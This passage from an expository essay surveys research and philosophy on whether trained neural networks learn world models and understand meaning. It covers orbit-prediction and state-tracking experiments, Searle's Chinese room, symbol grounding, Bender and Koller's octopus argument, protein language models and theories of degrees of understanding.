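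The program forced illegal moves in 97% of games even against a model trained on 10 million random chess games with the usual next-item task. Chess has vastly more positions than Manhattan has intersections, and random play covers only a tiny part of them. It is therefore risky to conclude from the taxi and Othello results that random data generally produces better world models.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

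In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it did not explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also covers falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had also learned the law of force behind them.

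A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions from positions recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Repeating the last position also gives a small error, because planets don't move far between observations, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller.

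Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, which means that they trained it further on a small number of examples. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor.

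In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on the transformer's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law on all five samples.

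The experiment establishes that the transformer's force predictions did not follow the correct law of gravity or any other simple law. The control shows that the program can find the correct law when the predictions follow it. The five formulas are not evidence that the transformer stored five laws of gravity, because the program has to return a short formula even for disordered numbers, and small differences between samples can then change that formula completely.

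A more serious objection to the test is that the force depends on the planet's own mass, which nobody could work out from the positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly guarded against this. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces to remove the effect of its mass. In the larger experiment, they included two known forces from every test orbit, so the transformer only had to predict how the force changed with distance. It failed in both cases, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

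The researchers also gave the task to three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt contained a planet's path and ten values of the force, but did not identify them as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the failure was in recognising from the numbers that it applied.

### The inductive bias probe

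The force experiment is one case of a more general method, the inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine a rule completely, so any learner has to favour some rules over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. If a model has learned the states of some world, then after a little training on a new task it should favour rules that depend on those states, and the probe measures whether it does.

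Despite its name, this is different from the probes that read a property off a model's activations. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with new random labels many times and calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

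Suppose a counter starts on square 1 of a line and moves left or right. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. The table shows predictions three imaginary models might make in four rounds of fine-tuning.

| What the model goes by | "right" (square 2) | "right, right, left" (square 2) | "right, right" (square 3) | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
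|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counter's position | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The last move | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nothing, it always predicts 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second model groups sequences by their last move, so it separates two sequences that end on the same square and merges two that end on different squares. The third respects state perfectly, but only because it treats all sequences alike, so both scores are necessary. Even the first model gets only 0.50 for distinguishing state, because random labels give two different squares the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that the best possible value of each is 1.

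They ran a version of this task with five squares. A transformer trained to predict moves always ranked a legal move first, but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The architecture therefore affected what the networks learned, even though both made only legal predictions. Scores for Othello were also well short of 1.

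The networks were more likely to confuse squares that shared the same legal moves than squares that did not. On a line of five squares, for example, the counter can go either way from squares 2, 3 and 4. This fits the Connect-4 argument, since training on the next move puts little immediate pressure on a network to separate states with the same next moves. Shai and colleagues' small transformers did separate such states when the difference mattered later, so later predictions can add that pressure, but it isn't always enough.

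For orbits, the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and velocity, so the researchers used an extended version of the probe. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. This is evidence about what the transformer carries over to new tasks, but its activations may still contain the state in some form that brief fine-tuning doesn't use.

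### Learning Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how its designers set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. The embeddings of these symbols started out random, so the transformer had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

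The published transformer learned the coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in its embeddings that best matched each coordinate, the R² was about 0.86. A circular orbit read off this way broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, and distances are hard to calculate from such a map. Finer bins make the problem worse. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

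The map may look poor because the transformer stores positions in a form that a linear readout misses, a possibility Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The transformer predicted positions very accurately, so it must have kept track of them somehow.

Instead of using bins, one can give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that built up as the network based new predictions on its earlier ones, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data tested.

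The network still did not learn Newton's model when its predictions improved. When it could see 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and direction of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. They recovered the force less precisely, with an R² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that this network used Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

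They then restricted the network to the two most recent positions. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse directly, but they are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, with units chosen so that its acceleration towards the sun is also 1, and a time step of 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. A network that is given only two positions has to calculate this pull or something equivalent. In the restricted network, the probes recovered the force with an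 R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The network with the longer context made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked Kepler's model. This is the clearest evidence in the exchange that accurate prediction doesn't determine which model a network learns. The failure Vafa and colleagues found was also avoidable, since a change in design was enough to produce a representation of the force.

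Liu and colleagues succeeded under easier conditions than those of the earlier experiment. They gave every orbit the same central mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier experiment the stars had different masses, so two positions would not have been enough to tell how strongly a star was pulling. Liu and colleagues also chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their evidence comes from linear probes, so it doesn't show that the network would apply the force to a new task, which the earlier experiment tested.

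Kepler's model correctly describes one planet's path around one star as an ellipse, even for orbits the network has never seen. It is therefore not a shortcut in the way that picking random columns in Connect-4 is. But it fails when the path is no longer an ellipse, for example when a second star passes nearby. Whether a network has learned a shortcut or a good model can thus depend on the questions it will have to answer.

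### Changing the task while keeping the data

Like the context window, the training task can change what a network learns. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, in which actions lead from one state to another according to a hidden rule. In one world, the action "right" always undoes the action "left", so a network that has seen "left" lead from state 2 to state 1 could infer that "right" leads from state 1 to state 2. The researchers left 5% of the moves out of the training data, choosing only moves that followed from the rule and the moves that remained.

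With ordinary training, networks received a sequence of alternating states and actions and predicted each new state. In the "left" and "right" world, transformers learned every move in the training data but got almost none of the others right. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. A world with two actions has only 2,048 moves, few enough for a network to memorise in something like Block's table, and nothing in the training task favours a better solution.

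The researchers then trained the network on the same paths, changing only its input: they hid the intermediate states, so it had to work out the combined effect of two actions. Accuracy on the missing moves rose to an average of 96% across several architectures and three kinds of rule. The rules were that one action undoes another, that the order of two actions doesn't matter, and that one action has the same effect as two others in succession.

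A similar change helped language models learn family relationships. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned models with up to 4 billion parameters on sentences about people with invented names. Some sentences named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first kind of sentence answered questions about grandparents correctly about 1% of the time, compared with 73% for models trained on the second kind.

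The improvement has limits. Some missing moves can be inferred directly from the training data, while others can be inferred only after the network has inferred another missing move. A transformer trained on two-step paths with the intermediate states hidden got 95% of the direct ones right, 49% of those that needed one prior inference and 15% of those that needed two. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%. But the transformers did not learn, at any path length from one to eight steps, that an action repeated three, four or five times led back to where it started.

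## The view that patterns among symbols cannot supply meaning

Better training tasks can remove some of a model's failures. The philosopher John Searle argued that even a computer program that never failed would understand nothing, because it only manipulates symbols and has no access to their meaning.

### Following rules without understanding

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, which isn't stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story, a position Searle called strong AI. He did not object to using computers as tools for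 studying the mind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another a list of questions, and his responses answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

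Searle argued that a program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, and that a person could follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean. He concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding, because programs have "only a syntax but no semantics".

Searle combined this conclusion with the claim that some brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the property of being about something. It follows that brains don't produce intentionality just by running a program. It also follows, he argued, that any machine with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He meant only the power to produce intentionality, which he thought need not come from neurons. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have it, and he regarded people as machines of a kind. In later work he tied the argument to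 consciousness.

The argument does not depend on who wrote the rules. A transformer works by arithmetic that a person could in principle do with pencil and paper, so the argument applies to a trained network as much as to Schank's programs.

The best-known answer is the systems reply, according to which the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

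A defender can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that a stomach understands, since it too can be described as processing information.

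Searle's memorisation answer infers that no part of the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't. This does not follow in general, since people's brains do many things that people can't explain or report. Saying that the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle comes next also assumes the point in dispute, because the program might keep track of who is in the restaurant and what he ate. But the systems reply offers only the system's good answers as a reason to think it understands, and Searle's question was whether good answers are enough.

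The scale of the task also makes it hard to have a reliable intuition about whether it could amount to understanding. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 20 years to run ESM-1b on each letter of a protein. Searle could reply that repeating an operation doesn't change what kind of operation it is.

Another reply is that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs. Searle answered that some of the symbols reaching him in the room could come from a camera, and some of those he sends out could move an arm, without his knowing it. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, since they add causal relations with the outside world.

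### A dictionary with no way out

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), asks how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, unlike the words in a book, which have meaning only because readers supply it. Harnad thought that connecting symbols to things in the world could solve the problem. He compared a system without such connections to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each unknown word leads to more unknown words, in what he called a merry-go-round. People who decipher ancient languages manage something similar, but they already know another language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thought the task was impossible for someone learning a first language. He added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, and such a collection would be similar to the training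 data of a language model three decades later.

Harnad's solution was to connect some words to perception. Suppose a system learns from experience to recognise and name horses and stripes. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could identify a zebra the first time it saw one. Words can therefore be grounded through other words that are already grounded. Harnad thought that a robot able to recognise and describe real things as well as people do would be grounded, though he conceded that this would not guarantee subjective meaning.

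Harnad did not think neural networks had this problem, because by his definition they were not symbol systems. But he had in mind networks that learned to recognise objects from sensory input. A language model starts from arbitrary symbols, as the dictionary reader does. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that such a model seems to face the same difficulty, with vectors (lists of numbers) in place of symbols.

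Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception and movement, and relational grounding connects it to other words. Communicative grounding occurs when people in conversation establish that they mean the same thing, and epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts. In their view, only referential grounding would solve Harnad's problem. They object that his own solution connects words to sensory representations, which are also inside the system, and does not explain what connects those representations to the world.

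According to Harnad's paper, the sensory representations are connected to horses causally, through a history of interaction with them. But if causes make the connection, the format of the representation matters less than Harnad suggested. A longer causal chain, through what other people see and write about horses, might then also make the connection.

### Form and communicative intent

Searle's argument is about running a program, whereas the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked what a system could learn in the first place. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke:

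M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. M is thus a set of pairs. One pair might consist of the words "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from it. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across its uses and helps the listener to do this. Both kinds of meaning connect language to something outside language. A model trained only to predict strings sees the expressions and never the other half of any pair, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the relation.

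They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

Small talk goes well. Then the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with anything, so it replies with a phrase that followed similar messages in the past, "Cool idea, great job!" The islander may find this reply meaningful, but only because she does all the interpreting. Finally, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail here.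 They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

As a prediction about behaviour, this has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that, because people constantly talk about new things, an octopus that had not learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But as with Block's machine, many possible procedures lie between storing every reply and grasping what the speaker intends.

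Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a more capable octopus, whose deception the islanders might never notice. Even this octopus doesn't seem to know what coconuts are, since it has never seen one and couldn't pick one out from a pile of objects.

An example that is not Bender and Koller's makes the principle more exact. In a mirror image of the two islands, everything on the left would be on the right, and the inhabitants would use the words "left" and "right" the other way round. They would send exactly the same messages. However long the octopus listened, it could not tell which pair of islands it was connected to, just as no number of tosses could reveal whether there were two coins or one coin and a magnet. So text alone does not always fix what words refer to. It can still narrow down the possibilities a great deal, and Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection"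 of meaning.

Their argument covers only systems trained purely on form. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from data that marks how two passages are related. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a model trained only on all the Java code on GitHub can't learn to run it, because the code doesn't include the results.

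Some code comes with unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because the expected output is part of the text, and learning what the code does would help a model predict it. The line between form and meaning is less sharp when text records the results of events in the world.

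In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this criticism its best-known name. They described a language model as a system that joins sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Much of their concern was practical, because people tend to treat fluent text as a sign that someone meant it.

The phrase makes a claim about meaning and a claim about mechanism. If "stitching" means joining familiar sequences, researchers can test for it, and the evidence is against it in at least some small models. For example, the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied tracked hidden states even when these made no difference to the next symbol. Defenders of the charge can reply that however much structure a model extracts from text, nothing connects that structure to the world. This reply repeats Bender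 and Koller's argument, and the image of the parrot adds nothing to it.

In a recent version of the argument, *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that meaning arises in practices where people make commitments, challenge each other and answer for what they say. On this view, only the human in a conversation with a language model does any of this, so meaning stays on the human side however capable the model becomes. Fenoglio accepts that no behavioural evidence could show otherwise, because the criterion is a position in a social practice and not an ability. The failed prediction about catapults therefore does not count against this view. But because the argument does not depend on what the model contains, it does little to settle whether a model's internal states are about anything.

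### Meaning as a role among other states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenge the assumption that meaning requires a connection to the world. They argue that the meaning of an internal state depends largely on its role, or how it relates to other states. For example, someone who knows what "bachelor" means can infer that a bachelor is unmarried, and someone who knows what "and" means can infer both A and B from "A and B". Reference seems to matter less, since "unicorn" is meaningful though there are no unicorns, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning though both refer to Venus. If roles supply meaning, finding out whether a model's internal states have meaning requires examining how they relate to each other, not just knowing that the model was trained only on text.

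Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that language models capture a wide range of relations between words, some of which plausibly reflect the words' roles in inference. The natural reply is that Harnad's dictionary also contains many relations between words, yet its reader still doesn't know what any of the words refers to. The mirror-image islands are a more precise example of the same difficulty, because "left" on one pair of islands has exactly the role that "right" has on the other.

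Even if such perfect symmetries are rare, as a defender can say, a description picks out coconuts only if some of its words already have their reference. Few things other than coconuts grow on palms, float, contain a sweet liquid and make good ammunition for a catapult, but "palm", "float" and "sweet" are words whose reference is also in question. Roles can account for much of what a competent speaker knows about coconuts, and a model trained on text could have a good deal of that knowledge, but roles don't explain why any of it is about coconuts.

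### Meaning as a function acquired in training

Other philosophers look for the missing connection in a state's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which what a mental representation is about depends partly on biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Similarly, a state in an animal's brain may be about predators because that state helped the animal's ancestors avoid them. Such theories can explain error, since a state whose function is to signal predators is wrong when it responds to a shadow.

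The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) applies this approach to language models and sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal relation to it. A history of selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can meet the first condition indirectly. People who see rain write about rain, and models train on what they write. This chain is long, but so are the chains of instruments, books and testimony through which people learn about quarks and ancient cities. Their main argument for the second condition concerns the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, internal states survive it partly because they carry correct information about the world,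 much as useful states survive evolution.

They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough for meaning. A model trained on the moves of a board game may develop states that track the board because tracking it helps predict the next move. On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. An image model might represent only patterns of pixels if its training never selected for anything beyond them.

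The strength of the argument about chatbots depends on what the training rewards. If people score the answers, a state may survive training because it tracks what they will approve of, which is not always what is true. The argument from prediction has a related problem. A state that responds to talk of rain may have the function of tracking rain or only of tracking what people write about it, and the two usually go together in the training data. Biologists face the same ambiguity when they ask whether a frog's brain represents flies or just small dark moving things. Function-based theories face this problem in general, but it is especially serious for a model trained only on text.

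Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the approach altogether. On this view, living organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and even very simple minds do so without representing anything. Language coordinates with this connection to the world but can't create it. If Cojocariu is right, an account of grounding shouldn't start with a theory of representation. But Cojocariu must then explain why a causal history of the right kind is not enough. Appealing to how organisms experience the world comes close to making grounding depend on consciousness.

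Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. So even if their argument succeeds, Searle could accept that a model's states carry information about hamburgers and still deny that the model understands the story.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod considers the meaning of a model's words rather than its internal states. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that words, like hearts, have functions that explain why they keep being reproduced. People keep using "rain" because it has helped speakers and hearers coordinate about rain. When a language model produces the word, it continues this history of copying, so its output can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts about rain. This is a good answer to the claim that the output means nothing until someone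 interprets it. It is less helpful for deciding whether the model understands the word, since a photocopy of a weather report is meaningful for much the same reason and doesn't understand anything.

### Applying the arguments to proteins

Searle, Harnad, and Bender and Koller were writing about minds and language, so the implications of their arguments for protein models have to be inferred. The argument from communicative intent changes most, because nobody intends anything by a protein, so there are no pairs of expression and intent for a protein language model to miss.

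Bender and Koller's Java example applies better to proteins, because their definition of what a program means doesn't mention a speaker. Running a program would correspond to the chain folding and the molecule then acting in a cell. A model trained only on sequences is like one trained on code without the results of running it. By their reasoning, the sequences should not contain enough information to recover those results. Yet ESM-1b's activations contain information about which parts of the chain touch.

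Protein strings can do this because they came into existence differently from most text.

| | Human text | Protein strings |
|---|---|---|
| What an item stands for | Whatever speakers use it for, which may not exist | An amino acid |
| What the order of the items follows | Grammar and the writer's purposes | The order of the parts in the molecule |
| What decided which strings are in the data | What people chose to write and keep | Which organisms survived, and which ones biologists sequenced |
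| How the data can mislead | Mistakes, lies and fiction | Sequencing errors, shared ancestry and uneven sampling |

Two of these differences weaken the grounding objection. One is that a protein string is partly like a diagram. The word "coconut" has no parts that correspond to parts of a coconut, whereas the letters in a protein string, though arbitrary, are in the same order as the amino acids in the chain.

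The other is that natural selection acted on what the molecules did. A protein that fails at an essential job tends to disappear along with its sequence, whereas a sentence about a catapult can be common even if the catapult would not work. Protein sequences therefore resemble code that has survived because it ran. This makes the causal condition in *The Vector Grounding Problem* easier to meet, since the path from the molecule to the data doesn't pass through anyone's description of how the molecule folds.

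The condition about selection is harder to meet. Evolution gave proteins their functions, but the model's internal states get theirs from training, which rewards only the prediction of letters. Suppose positions 30 and 95 of a protein don't touch but change together because both help it bind to another molecule. An internal state that responds to this pair reduces the loss just as it would if they touched. If the state's function were to track contacts, this response would be an error, but training doesn't penalize it. On this reasoning, the state's function is to track something broader, such as whether two positions constrain each other.

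That would still be a fact about proteins, because the constraint comes from what the molecules do. It also fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model's states may have content that doesn't match human concepts. Further training on laboratory measurements could change this, since training would then keep states because they helped predict what real molecules do. Testing finished designs in a laboratory has this effect only if the results are used in further training.

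Other parts of the objection also apply to protein models. The Chinese room argument needs only new symbols. A person who knew no chemistry could fill in missing letters by carrying out ESM-1b's arithmetic, and would never find out that the letters stood for molecules. If biologists had swapped the letters for lysine and tryptophan throughout the database before training, a model would have learned the same patterns under the new names.

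Proteins have a version of the mirror-image islands. The amino acids in natural proteins all have the same handedness, except for one that is symmetrical. If life had used their mirror images throughout, the chemistry would have worked the same way and the recorded sequences could have been identical. A model trained on sequences alone therefore lacks the information to determine which kind of molecule they describe, although a drug that fits one might not fit the other.

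It is less clear how much it matters that the model has no contact with the molecule. Chemists have never seen a lysine molecule with the naked eye either, and they know its structure through instruments, diagrams and inference. Harnad could answer that a chemist's idea of lysine eventually rests on things people can perceive, such as a colour change in a test tube, just as the idea of a zebra rests on horses and stripes. A protein language model has no such perceptions to build on. In one respect it has less to draw on than a language model trained on ordinary text, which has sentences that relate lysine to diet, charge and test tubes.

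Fenoglio's claim that correctness lies entirely with the people who use a model's output also fits proteins less well than it fits conversation. People choose the target for a designed protein and decide how strongly it must bind, but whether it binds doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the model's output.

Rao and colleagues connected ESM-1b's internal numbers to contacts by supplying known structures and fitting a regression. Harnad would call such an interpretation parasitic on the researchers' knowledge. But they needed very little of that knowledge, because a regression fitted on one protein of known structure worked on others. In Harnad's own theory, a few grounded symbols can pass their grounding on to many more, and the theory sets no minimum number.

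## The view that understanding comes in kinds and degrees

If a system can have a few grounded symbols or many, perhaps it can also understand a subject a little or a lot. Philosophers who study human understanding have their own reasons for thinking it comes in degrees. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) gives the example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the fire started but can't explain how wiring starts one. The standard for understanding also varies with the setting. Saying that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit may show understanding in a classroom but not in a university seminar.

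Wei has developed a logic for such cases. It uses t : φ for "t explains φ" and Kᵢ for "person i knows that". In an earlier version, person i understands why φ is true if

∃t₁ ∃t₂ Kᵢ(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)).

This means the person knows an explanation t₁ of the fact and an explanation t₂ of why t₁ explains it. For the fire, t₁ is the faulty wiring, and t₂ might be that a damaged wire can get hot enough to ignite the wall around it. The child has only t₁. The 2026 version replaces this single threshold with numbered levels. Level 1 is a minimal grasp like the child's, level 2 is everyday understanding, and higher levels are scientists' standards. Ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every level. Anyone who meets a high standard for a fact also meets the lower ones. Comparisons between people always concern a particular fact.

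### What understanding adds to knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what the child lacks. Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm think it is a grasp of how things are connected. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare a new driver with a mechanic. The driver knows the rule to pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid circulating through the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so the mechanic can work out what to repair.

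Alison Hills and Henk de Regt put more weight on abilities. Someone who understands why an engine overheated can explain why it did and say what would have happened if the thermostat had worked. De Regt emphasises using a theory to make predictions, including rough ones made without exact calculation.

Michael Strevens holds that understanding requires a correct explanation. On this account, an astronomer who accurately predicted eclipses from a theory in which the Sun circles the Earth would not understand why eclipses happen.

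Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in "Understanding as Compression" that people understand something to the extent that they have a compact representation from which they can recover useful details. This is close to the link Sutskever drew between prediction and compression. Queloz and Beckmann object that some compression brings no insight. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, but a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand. Wilkenfeld could reply that the stenographer achieves very little compression and so gains very little understanding. But even a little seems too generous, because the shorthand version gives no positions for the nights that Brahe missed. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related, and that compression is a by-product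 of having one.

### Three tiers of organisation

These accounts matter for AI because models' successes and failures seem to contradict each other. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, in a 2023 article that Queloz and Beckmann quote, took the brittleness of AI systems (their unpredictable errors and failure to generalise robustly) as a key sign that the systems lack understanding. Yet the same systems solve problems that seem to require understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, write that what the models' performance reveals about their cognition is still highly disputed.

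One way to make sense of the mixed record is to assess understanding task by task rather than for a whole model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) do this by distinguishing three tiers of understanding, each requiring a different kind of internal organisation.

Conceptual understanding requires features, which are directions in a language model's activations. A feature might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, connecting these different presentations of one thing. Beckmann and Queloz also require the feature to respond specifically to that bridge, not to bridges in general, and to affect what the model says.

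Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features. Some of these connections are facts that training has fixed in the model's parameters, such as the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Others change with the input, as when a model trained on Othello moves tracks the discs on the board.

For Beckmann and Queloz, principled understanding requires a circuit, a group of components that carry out a procedure for a whole class of cases. Their main example is a small network that learned to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, and replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Language models also have circuits that can continue any repeated sequence of words. Although these circuits are general, Beckmann and Queloz count them only as a step towards principled understanding, because they don't connect any facts.

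They also find that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude ones. The Othello model, for instance, seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may be enough. A model can therefore understand one task and use shortcuts for another, or combine the two within a single task, so the tiers can't be used to rank whole models. For example, the network that learned to add on a dial reached the top tier for that operation but has no concept of anything else.

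### Fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a definition meant to apply equally to people, machines and organisations. A system understands a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model's terms to the target, such as the convention that K stands for lysine.
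- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The condition about memorising is partly a matter of compression. On a dial with 113 positions, 110 + 5 gives 2, and there are 12,769 possible sums. Storing the answers in a table takes about 6.8 bits each, or 87,000 bits in all, while the rule for working them out fits in a few hundred. But shortcuts can compress data too, so Freeborn also asks whether predictions survive changes that shouldn't matter:

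p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)).

Here p̂ is the prediction that system S makes about situation ω, and π is a change that doesn't affect the property. For protein contacts, π might replace a protein with a distant relative that has the same fold. Although Freeborn suggests that π could include relabelling in some symbolic tasks, a protein model could fail Batra and Keluskar's test, which renames the amino acids, and still satisfy his definition. This is because renaming breaks the convention that K stands for lysine, which Freeborn treats as part of the system.

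Freeborn distinguishes several kinds of understanding. Understanding is structural if relations in the internal model mirror relations in the target, and reductive if the system derives a property of the target from something more fundamental. It is causal if the model also captures what would happen if someone intervened, though he leaves this kind for others to develop. Understanding can also be tacit, like that of a physicist who catches a ball without using Newton's equations. The scientific ideal is reductive, explicit and unified understanding, as with Newton's laws.

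According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep networks often have real understanding but fall short of this ideal. They tend to cover a subject with a patchwork of rules, each reliable only in its own area. Training finds such patchworks easily, and a low loss leaves little pressure to replace them with something more unified.

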